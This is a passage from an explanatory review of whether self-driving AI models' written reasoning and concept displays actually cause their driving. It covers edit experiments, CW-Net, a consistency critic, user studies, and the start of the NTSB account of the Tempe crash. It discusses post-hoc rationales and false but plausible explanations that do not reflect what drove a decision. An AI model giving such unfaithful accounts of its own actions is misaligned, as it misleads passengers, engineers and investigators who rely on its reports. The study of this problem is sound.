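The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Li Auto, a carmaker in China. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on the company's own data for two tasks. In the first, the car has to find a place such as the exit in an underground car park. The model looks at signs and arrows, writes its reasoning, and then gives a command in words, such as "turn right" at a certain point. In the second, the model drives on open roads towards a target someone named, such as a silver SUV, and outputs five points of a path.

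They then replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that did not fit the scene. In the car-park task, the F1 score (which combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of the right commands it found) fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. When they kept the model's own description of the scene and only reversed words such as "left" and "right", the score fell to 16.8%. These drops show that the model's commands depended on the written reasoning in this task.

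The results look different on the path task, where the unrelated text raised the average distance from the recorded path from 1.83 to 2.00 metres and reversed directions raised it to 1.88. These distances are errors against a human's path, so they can't be compared with the displacements in the table above. The model's path could move from one side of the human's to the other with almost no change in error. From 1.83 and 2.00, we can conclude only that the unrelated text moved the path by an average of between 0.17 metres (their difference) and 3.83 metres (their sum).

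Lin and colleagues provide a second measure that allows a fairer comparison of the two tasks. They took the probability that the model assigned to the correct output, replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding, and calculated

c = log p(correct, with the reasoning) − log p(correct, with padding).

They did the same for the images, using a black frame instead of padding. For the worded commands, c was 1.81 for the reasoning and 0.25 for the images. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, removing the reasoning divided the probability of the correct command by about 6, and removing the images divided it by 1.3. For the paths, c was 0.09 for the reasoning and 0.48 for the images, so removing the reasoning divided the probability by only 1.1, and removing the images divided it by 1.6.

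The difference makes sense given what the model has to produce. In the car-park data, the reasoning ends with a line such as "the navigation decision is to turn right", and the command that follows is "turn right". The model can copy the command from that line, but it can't copy a path, because the line contains no distances. Lane markings, other cars and the car's own speed are much better sources for those.

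This partly reconciles the studies. The written reasoning had a strong influence when the output was also text, but its influence ranged from none to moderate in the studies that measured paths. So the design of the rest of the car matters. If other software carries out the written command, a false sentence about an exit sign can cause the car to turn the wrong way. If the car follows the model's trajectory and only logs the words, the same sentence may have had almost no effect.

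Developers seeking better performance may also move away from reasoning that controls the car. In the car-park task, writing the reasoning first raised the score of Li Auto's weakest model from 63.7% to 68.9%, but lowered the best model's score from 73.5% to 72.1%. When Lin and colleagues trained the best model to decide first and explain afterwards, it reached 74.5%, and its path error on the other task fell slightly, from 1.83 to 1.80 metres. Better-written reasoning placed before the decision also helped, so the order is not the only factor. But a carmaker that reverses the order to gain two points gets an explanation that cannot have caused the decision, because the decision came first.

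### From released models to cars on sale

None of these experiments tested software in a customer's car. Manalu and colleagues ran models that anyone can download, and Song and colleagues trained their own. Li Auto's study comes closest because it used scenes from the company's customers, but it too scored outputs on stored recordings. Written reasoning may also affect driving differently in a smaller model that a developer derives from an Alpamayo teacher model than in the teacher itself.

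The percentages therefore should not be applied to other models. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share a design, yet swapping the decision had almost seven times as large an effect in one as in the other. A developer who cites a favourable result for Alpamayo 1.5 to support its own product shows very little, as does a critic who cites AutoVLA's 0.012 metres against that product.

The cause of the weak link is more likely than its size to carry over to other companies' models. Any model that is trained on recorded driving and given the car's recent motion can use that motion to plan a good trajectory without relying on its written reasoning. A bigger model would not necessarily fix this. Song and colleagues gave the false sideways speed to GPT-4o, a much larger general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and its planned endpoint moved by 2.55 metres even though its text correctly described a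 car going straight. They tested one older model that was not trained for driving, so the result may not hold for current ones.

A car on the road also replans several times a second, but for most of the edits, the effect was measured on a single plan. A half-metre shift in one plan might disappear in the next, or it might grow if the model writes the same wrong sentence each time. Errors could build up in the simulated drives by Song and colleagues, and replacing the decision in the text still made almost no difference, but their models were not the ones that responded most strongly to text.

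Outsiders can't easily test whether a commercial system's written reasoning steers the car, because the test requires changing the text after the model writes it and before the model plans. A passenger or crash investigator who receives only the finished sentence can't do that. Some designs rule out the test even for the developer. Manalu and colleagues had to leave out three models for such reasons. Impromptu fills in a fixed template instead of writing about the particular scene, and AutoDrive-R2 mixes its coordinates into free text with no separate decision to edit. OmniDrive does not use the reasoning as an input when it computes its trajectory, so its design already shows that the reasoning does not steer the car.

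## Can the reasons be built into the decision?

A driving VLA's text may not match its actions because the model can plan without using that text. A designer can prevent this by making the choice of trajectory depend only on named quantities. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional did so with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) described an early version nearly two years before and called it the first real-world demonstration of a self-driving car whose explanations are both interpretable and causally faithful.

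### A new last layer for an old planner

Motional's planner does not work from camera images. Perception software gives it a list of nearby objects, along with the map and the route. One part of the network proposes several candidate trajectories, and another condenses the scene and each candidate i into a list of numbers, zᵢ. A final layer, R, turns that list into a single score, called the reward:

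rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of human driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. A candidate's reward is higher the more it resembles what a human driver would do. The reward comes without a reason because the numbers in zᵢ have no labels.

To make CW-Net, they replaced R with two new layers. The first, C, is a concept layer. It turns zᵢ into one value for each of several named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, R′, computes the reward from those values and nothing else:

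r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

They froze the rest of the network and trained the two new layers together. C learned from scenes labelled with the type of situation, and R′ learned to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. A screen in the car shows the concept values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

In simulated drives on nuPlan, the planners with and without the new layers differed by less than 1% on every measure. A small difference is desirable because R′ is trained to copy the old planner, including its faults. The old planner was competitive with the leading entries in a public nuPlan competition, though slightly weak at pulling away from a standstill.

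In this design, R′ has no input except the concept values, so if someone overwrote them, the choice among the candidates could only follow the new values. A driving VLA's stated reasoning lacks that guarantee. The road tests show why Tomov (2026) goes too far in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post on Motional's website, by concluding, "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it".

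### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In the first of three situations, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and parked cars were nearby. The driver drove the car manually to a spot further from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove off.

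The parked cars may well have been the reason for the stop, but moving the test car also changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test. This situation also involved a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and did not help choose the trajectory. The concept value therefore could not have caused the stop, and the test is not evidence that decisions pass through the concepts.

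In the second situation, the car braked every time it came to a certain traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with nearly the same pattern of speeds and concept values. By the team's measure of distance between patterns, the runs with and without the cone were 1.6 apart for speed and 1.12 for the concept, while randomly chosen events were more than 200 apart on average.

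That is a proper but-for test, and it rules out the cone as a necessary cause. It is less conclusive about the concept "approaching stopped vehicle". The concept's value rose before the car braked, and across all the tests a rise above 50% went with a drop in speed, but another concept could have risen at the same time and caused the braking. To check, an engineer could hold that value near zero as the car nears the spot and see whether it drives on. This is much easier than editing a camera image, because R′ takes only a short list of numbers.

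In the third situation, the driver repeatedly approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

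This is probably the most useful of the three results, because the car's behaviour alone gave no sign of a dangerous fault. It also contradicts the claim that a concept triggers all braking. Tomov reports the backup system's role in the same post. CW-Net explains the planner's choice, but here the vehicle did something else.

Even the near-zero value for "close to cyclist" only suggested that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, because the planner could in principle have responded through another concept, such as "close to another vehicle". Kenny and colleagues also mention that the training data may have had too few cyclists. The driver was right to be more careful, but only the later analysis established that the planner would have hit the cyclist.

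### What the viewers learned

To see whether other people would react as the driver had, Kenny and colleagues showed 120 people online a simulation of the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and a control group received a generic one so that both had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had made the car brake. Average agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the CW-Net group, a large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

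The study measured whether people gave up a false belief but didn't check whether they gained a true one. If the screen had shown an invented value, such as "pedestrian ahead" at 80%, people might have doubted the cone just as much. A third group shown false concept values would have tested this.

The version in *Nature* includes different studies. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed data from 99 people to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. Prediction is a better test than agreement, because someone who believes a false explanation will often predict wrongly. However, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings used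 in the 99-person study, so the concept values on the screen had not caused the movements in the video.

### A label is not a meaning

In the 2024 version, the concept labels had a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 scenes involved a stopped vehicle ahead, C would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes without one. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a training set of 130 million labelled examples and credits it with accurate recognition in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes that the published validation results still show classification errors.

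An explanation can be faithful even if its label is wrong. If a high value in the "approaching stopped vehicle" unit made the planner brake at the cone, then the car did brake because of that unit, even though the road was clear. But the unit is high in 335 scenes, and only 77 of them contain a stopped vehicle, so it responds to something broader than its name suggests, and the planner brakes for that broader thing. A safety driver who takes the name literally would be unprepared for most of the scenes in which the unit is high.

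It is also odd that the car drove so well, because errors on this scale should have made the driving noticeably worse if R′ had received only what the labels describe. The concept values probably carry more information than their names convey, which is possible because they are graded. To a person, "close to cyclist" at 2% and at 4% both mean that there is no cyclist, but R′ could learn to treat the difference as a sign that the road bends.

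Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) developed measures of it that strongly predict how a model behaves when someone overrides its concepts. They found substantial leakage in Concept Embedding Models, networks that represent each concept by a list of numbers, whatever settings they chose. CW-Net has one number per concept, which leaves less room for leakage. But if the driving target also adjusts C, as it usually does when engineers train two layers together, training rewards any leak that helps R′ copy the old planner.

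The formula for r′ᵢ works only if the concept values differ between candidate trajectories, because those differences decide what the car does. All the candidates start from the same scene, so if the concepts described only the scene, every candidate would have the same concept values and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing.

Some differences between trajectories make sense, since a car that brakes soon stops getting closer to a stopped vehicle, while a car that holds its speed does not. But suppose the braking trajectory gets 72% for "approaching stopped vehicle", the trajectory that holds speed gets 70%, and R′ picks the first because of those two points. The screen shows 72%, and the driver concludes that the car is braking for a stopped vehicle. If the car had driven on, the screen would have shown 70%, and the driver could still have concluded that there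 was a stopped vehicle ahead. Also showing the values for the best rejected trajectory would reveal what made the difference. This comparison would not help if every candidate slowed down, because the braking would have been decided before any concept was used.

CW-Net also can't show why a concept value rose. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can show that a scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not what the resemblance consists of. Their earlier method compared each scene with particular examples, and they suggest combining the two methods. At the cone, the engineers could at least ask a better question than before, which was what made the scene resemble one with a stopped vehicle. Because this planner works from a list of objects, they could investigate by deleting the objects one at a time and rerunning the planner.

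### Rewarding text that fits the driving

Driving VLAs have no layer that forces the trajectory to depend on their text, so Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between the two through training. They first checked whether ordinary training already does this by comparing two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples, one trained only on examples and one also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene.

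If the text guided the driving, better trajectories should have come with better text. Sideways accuracy did improve most reliably where the annotator preferred the later model's text, but it also improved where neither text fitted the scene and where the earlier model's text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples spread over several categories.

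They then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, to make five checks:

- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The named manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the named manoeuvre.
- The trajectory also fits the justification.

The last check is meant to catch a trajectory that matches a broad label such as "lane keeping" but not the reason given for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the labels for training Pinocchio. On 100 sample texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs, was 87% overall. Its lowest score was 78%, for judging whether the justification follows from the description.

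During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for satisfying the critic. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward was

−ADE + Σ log c(u, v),

where c(u, v) is the probability, according to Pinocchio, that a pair such as description and justification is consistent. The logarithm is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and strongly negative when it is near 0.

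Foutter and colleagues trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared this reward with several others, including one that had another model grade the text against an expert's reasoning:

| Training | ADE (m) | Description fits images | Trajectory fits manoeuvre | Trajectory fits justification | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
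| Examples only | 6.12 | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for path only | 4.17 | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The reported gains of 18% and 4% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. However, the path error was about 4% higher than with the reward for the path alone. Pinocchio helped most with linking the text to the trajectory, and less with making the description true to the scene.

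Gemini supplied the labels for the critic and also graded the final texts. A model trained to meet Gemini's standards has an advantage when Gemini does the grading. The lead over the second-best method was only 2.4 points on about 15,000 American test scenarios, which is small enough for that advantage to matter.

To test rare situations, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add dangers to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. A response counted in full only if the text identified the danger and the trajectory reacted accordingly. The Pinocchio-trained model did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. The paper's summary reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five successes against three, which could easily be chance.

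In the same test, the Pinocchio-trained model's trajectory reacted suitably in 21 scenes (31.8%). In 16 of those 21, the text and the trajectory did not together form a coherent response to the danger. The images were unlike anything the models had seen in training, and Foutter and colleagues treat the figures only as a sign of direction.

Consistency is necessary for a faithful text but not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. The training may only have made the text better at predicting a trajectory that the model computes from the images anyway. One of their comparison methods addressed causation more directly, because its reward depended on what happened when other reasoning was swapped in. It scored 43.9% for overall consistency, barely more than the method that rewarded only the path. Its text may still have gained influence over the trajectory, but the consistency score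 doesn't measure that. To find out, researchers would have to edit the text before the model plans, as Manalu and colleagues did with the public models.

### Comparing words and path before the car moves

A developer can also compare the text with the trajectory while the car is driving. Foutter and colleagues mention recent work that discards actions inconsistent with a model's written plan. For example, if a driving VLA writes "yield to the pedestrian" and proposes ten trajectories, the check removes those in which the car does not slow down, and the car follows one of the rest.

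This filter gives the text some control over the trajectory. If someone changed "yield" to "keep speed", different trajectories would survive, even if the text had no effect on which ones the model proposed. A developer could instead have the system keep the trajectory and rewrite the text to match, which would produce a post-hoc rationale. The logs would show text and trajectory in agreement either way, so an investigator would need to know which method the car uses.

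Giving the text control is risky when the text is wrong. If the model writes "keep speed" while its trajectories brake for a child, a strict filter would reject the braking trajectories. It would be safer if the check could only make the car more cautious, or hand over to a backup system when the text and trajectory don't match. If the car stops because of such a hand-over, the log should record the mismatch as the reason, not the child.

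The check also makes mistakes. Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 88% in detecting whether a trajectory fits the named manoeuvre. If it is right 88% of the time for both good and bad pairs, and 17.5% of plans are mismatched, the share that remained in the German test, then out of 1,000 plans it would catch 154 of the 175 mismatches, miss 21 and reject 99 good plans. A car that replans several times a second would have about a quarter of its plans rejected. Simple arithmetic would be more reliable for some manoeuvres, since software can calculate from the planned speeds whether a car slows down. Neither method would catch a false reason that happens to justify the same path.

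### Planners with readable costs

Engineers can avoid learned concepts and text altogether by writing the planner's score in terms that people already understand. A simple planner of this kind might add up three penalties for each candidate trajectory τ and choose the lowest total:

J(τ) = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × delay.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each penalty counts. In the braking case, suppose holding speed has a penalty of 8, all for collision risk, while braking has a penalty of 2 for discomfort and 1 for delay. The planner brakes because 3 is less than 8, and an engineer can see from the log that collision risk made the difference. To find out whether the pedestrian mattered, the engineer deletes the pedestrian and recalculates. If the risk penalty is still 8 because of the car ahead, the planner would have braked without the pedestrian.

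Someone wrote the formula for "delay" here, so the label can't come to mean something else, as it can in a concept layer. IGP2, the planner in the main CEMA experiments, works in a similar way with named manoeuvres. But the inputs usually still come from neural networks, and the log doesn't show how the networks produced them. If engineers fit the weights to recorded driving, the weights are still readable, but no one chose their values for a reason.

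The 2023 nuPlan planning competition is evidence that a planner this simple need not drive worse than a learned one. A very simple planner that relied on hand-written rules, such as searching the map for the centre line of the lane to follow, beat a large field of competitors. On the part of the task that compared plans with recorded human driving, the best results came from using the centre line alone and ignoring all other road users.

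A planner that ignores other cars scored well, which suggests that the test is a poor measure of driving. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) cites studies in which such comparisons with recordings did not correlate with real-world driving performance. Simulated drives are a better measure, but their results depend strongly on how the simulated traffic behaves. If the other cars also follow simple rules, a rule-based planner may handle them better than it would handle people. The competition is also three years old, and its planners received a ready-made list of objects, which an end-to-end system has to work out from images. The results therefore show only that readability reduced performance little on this benchmark, with or without learned concepts. They do not show how well hand-written rules would handle a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

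### Obeying a rule and acting on it

Engineers can also write traffic law in a form that software can check. Take the rule that a driver must stop on amber if it is safe to do so. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking rate b, needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

to stop. At 40 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², that is about 26 metres. If the stop line is 30 metres away, the car has to stop.

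Someone has to decide what "safe" means before the software can apply the rule. If the regulator considers braking harder than 2 m/s² too abrupt for the traffic behind, the stopping distance becomes 36 metres, and the same car may drive on. Both readings of the rule are reasonable.

The check needs only the speed, the distance and the colour of the light, so it justifies the braking but does not explain it.

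A rule is part of the explanation for a decision when it changes that decision. Suppose the planner's first choice is to drive on, the rule checker rejects that trajectory, and the car brakes. "It braked because of the amber rule" is then a faithful explanation. If the planner's first choice was already to brake and the checker approved it, the same sentence is only a justification. To distinguish the two cases later, the car has to store the planner's first choice, the trajectory the car followed, and which component made the change. In the cyclist test, this record would have shown that the planner's first choice at the first stop was to drive on.

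## Do explanations help drivers and passengers?

People in a car usually get an explanation as a sentence or a picture on a screen, without the log that would show whether it is true. Researchers have studied how these explanations affect people, and three effects are easy to confuse. A person may like the explanation, trust the car more, or predict more accurately what the car will do next. An explanation can have the first two effects without the third. For example, if a car responds only to brake lights, the explanation "It slowed for the pedestrian" may please and reassure a passenger, but the passenger will then wrongly expect the car to stop for a pedestrian on an empty road.

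More trust is not always desirable. If a car handles crossings well by day and badly at night, a good explanation would raise trust by day and lower it at night, and a questionnaire about trust in general might show no change. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of trust, anxiety and mental workload, noted that, surprisingly, explanations had not always led people to trust self-driving cars more or to prefer them. That alone does not mean the explanations failed.

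### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 university students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when a collision was imminent, for example when someone stepped into the road. One group heard only what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), one heard only why ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and one heard nothing.

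Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, while those who also heard why did so least often, 1.06 times. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car did not control. Hearing only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference to students' driving compared with silence. But students who heard a reason rated the car higher on an index of four qualities, including helpfulness and reliability (24.32 against 21.35).

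The driving result is fragile. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on running over the road edge. Based on their test statistic, an effect at least that strong would appear on a single measure about 1.1% of the time if the messages had no effect. With six independent measures, at least one would show such an effect by chance about 6% of the time.

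The study's finding about drivers' feelings is harder to interpret. It reports that drivers felt worst when they heard both messages, but their average score was higher with both messages (15.57) than without the message about braking (11.75), and the paper says higher scores are better. The paper may have described the scale backwards, in which case its conclusion could still be right.

If the conclusion is right, drivers disliked the fuller message but drove best with it. In Wang's simulator study of 39 people, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers instead preferred more information but may have reacted more slowly to hazards when they got it. In both cases, a carmaker that chose the message drivers liked best might have chosen the less safe one.

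### What passengers want to see

Passengers do not have to steer, so they may want different explanations from drivers. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations on real roads, using mixed-reality displays. Passengers saw what the car perceived, where its attention was, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and their awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the car drove as it did. From this line of work, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that passengers need to know what the car is doing rather than why.

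*When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites evidence that seems to contradict this. It reports that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. The disagreement arises partly because the studies count different things as a "why". The reason given in the simulator study, "Obstacle ahead", reports something in the road, as does a display of what the car perceives. The "why" in the on-road study was an attention map, which passengers have to interpret and which can highlight things that don't affect the driving. Passengers may have disliked the map because it was hard to read, not because it gave a reason.

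The on-road study also can't show whether passengers benefit from true reasons. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), it used a "wizard", a hidden person who drives while the passengers believe that the car is driving itself. An attention map from a neural network can't explain that person's braking. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *TimelyTale* with an experiment in which passengers' perceptions and behaviour did not differ significantly between real automation and a hidden driver. This supports the method, but it also suggests that passengers' impressions are poor evidence of what is controlling the car.

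### "It wanted to let her cross"

People readily explain a car's behaviour by its purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people watch short animations of traffic from above and write about a blue car. For each scene, they described what the car did, why it chose those actions to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what change to the scene would have made it act differently. Of the 361 descriptions of what the car did, 138 mentioned a purpose, with phrases such as "to let" or "in order to", although the question had not asked for one. Another 382 people rated 986 of the answers to the other three questions.

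The raters slightly preferred answers about purposes and influences to answers about a changed scene, by 0.09 and 0.10 points respectively on a five-point scale. Asking writers for purposes therefore did no better than asking them for influences. The strongest predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an answer dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. But the same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked an answer may also have seen more purpose in it. Half the writers had read that the car was self-driving and the other half had read only that it was "a car", but this made no significant difference to the ratings.

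The preference matters because a purpose implies more than a cause. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. The explanation "It wanted to let her cross" likewise suggests that the car would have found a way to let the pedestrian cross even if she had hesitated or turned back for a dropped bag. But a network trained by imitation may contain nothing that represents her getting across. If it braked only because the car ahead did, it might drive on as soon as that car moved, with her still in the road, and a listener who had accepted the purpose would be badly wrong about what the car would do.

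Explanations do not have to cite a purpose to satisfy people. One published example of a well-rated answer, which scored 4.8 out of 5, says that the car stopped to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. Another, which scored 4.78, says that two pedestrians waiting to cross influenced the car. The second answer mentions letting them cross, but it is mostly about causes, which engineers can test by removing the pedestrians from the scenario. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that after an accident, a company could make the car seem responsible by talking about its intentions, which would draw attention away from its designers.

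Ratings may even favour explanations that are less useful for prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier research in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict what a system would do, but those systems were very simple, such as a program that decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by purpose help people predict a self-driving car. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, reports that contrastive explanations are best for understanding. This is some reason to doubt that the explanations people find most satisfying also help them most.

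### Wrong reasons from a car that drives well

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives correctly but its explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives, such as a car slowing for a pedestrian, and gave each drive three different explanations. The accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version had the right action and the wrong reason ("Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road"), and a third had both wrong ("Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road"). Each participant watched nine drives in all three versions, with identical driving each time. The average results, with ratings from 0 to 10, were:

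| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone halved satisfaction and cut the share of people who would rely on the car by a third. If acting on the wrong description would have caused an accident, satisfaction and confidence fell by almost another half point.

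Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues may have been reasoning sensibly when they lowered their opinion of driving that had not changed, though the researchers found this surprising. If a car reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its perception may be faulty, and the next mistake could affect the braking. That inference is sound only if the explanation uses the same perception as the driving. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake may come from that program alone, and a passenger has no way to tell whether it does.

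The effect may be smaller in a real car. Participants saw the same drive with three different explanations, which made the errors hard to miss, and their average age was under 24. They also said what they would do in a hypothetical situation instead of taking control. The results for different kinds of scene are even more tentative. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in scenes that people rated difficult and less in scenes they rated dangerous. But difficulty and danger usually went together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 scenes.

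Carmakers could avoid such losses of trust by making explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) illustrate a "transparency paradox" with a car that mistakes a van for a bus. The mistake may not matter if the car would leave the same space for either, but "slowing for a bus" would still worry a passenger who can see a van, whereas "slowing for a vehicle" would not. The vaguer explanation may be better for passengers, but a safety driver would miss an early sign that the car's perception is unreliable.

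### False reasons that fit the scene

All the errors in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were visible through the windscreen. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" counted as accurate because a pedestrian was crossing. If a car's network had braked only for the brake lights ahead, that explanation would be false, but it would still fit everything the passenger could see. Trust fell after obvious errors, but passengers would be unlikely to notice this one, so the risk of losing their trust gives a developer little reason to correct it.

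Kaufman and colleagues cite a study outside driving by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Drivers know more about roads than most people know about medical images, which may help them notice when an explanation mentions a cyclist who isn't there. But it doesn't help them work out which of two visible objects made a network brake. The online study of CW-Net can't show whether false concept values would have fooled people, because no participant saw any.

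An experiment could test whether false explanations do harm by showing three groups of people a car whose network responds only to brake lights. One group would get no explanation, one would read that the car braked for the vehicle ahead, and one would read that it braked for a pedestrian. Everyone would then predict whether the car would stop for a pedestrian with no other vehicles on the road. If the third group trusted the car more than the first but predicted worse, the false explanation would have done harm, even though it would look like a success in a satisfaction survey.

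### How much fits into a few seconds

Explanations seem to build trust best when they come before the car acts. "Explanations after the fact don't seem to do much," Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan told DBusiness in *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. *TimelyTale* cites two experiments with similar results. A car can announce a planned lane change in good time, but in an emergency it has to brake first. At 40 km/h a car travels 11 metres every second, so waiting one second to announce its braking would add 11 metres to its stopping distance. Even the London driving instructor whom Omeiza and colleagues recorded sometimes stated his plan only while carrying it out or afterwards.

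An explanation that comes before an action may not be its cause, as the experiments on driving VLAs showed. It also has to be short, because people speak at about two and a half words a second. "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second to say, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 31 metres. In the simulator study, the alert came within about a second of the braking, so the longer message would still have been playing as the car slowed. An 11-word sentence from Alpamayo, such as the one about nudging left past a stopped truck, would take over four seconds. Reading is faster than listening, but it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

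A safety driver with two seconds to take over has time for about five words, and needs some of that time to steer or brake. "Pedestrian not detected" would be more useful than a full account of why the car is holding its speed. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* warns that constant explanations can overload drivers, and recommends alerts at particular moments, such as when a sensor fails, conditions change substantially or the driver has to take over. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that explanations designed to support drivers' awareness of the situation helped them assess the car's behaviour accurately when something unexpected happened.

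A passenger in a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, cannot take over and may be reading or watching a film. Kim and colleagues suggest spoken explanations for passengers who are looking at something else, but any explanation can interrupt them. For *TimelyTale*, they recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation, and found that the car's motion and the passengers' bodily signals best predicted those moments.

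Robotaxi passengers still have a few decisions to make, such as whether to get in when it starts to snow. To decide, they need to know the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it is approved for. Kim and colleagues worry that passengers who trust a car too much will assume it can drive in any conditions. A message before the ride that the car does not drive in heavy snow would help more with that decision than an explanation of each stop.

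## What do crash investigators and the law ask for?

Crash investigators, unlike passengers, can demand a self-driving system's logs and question the company that built it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, did this after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

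The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. It was travelling at about 72 km/h at night when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system tracked her with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's own data:

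| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
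| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

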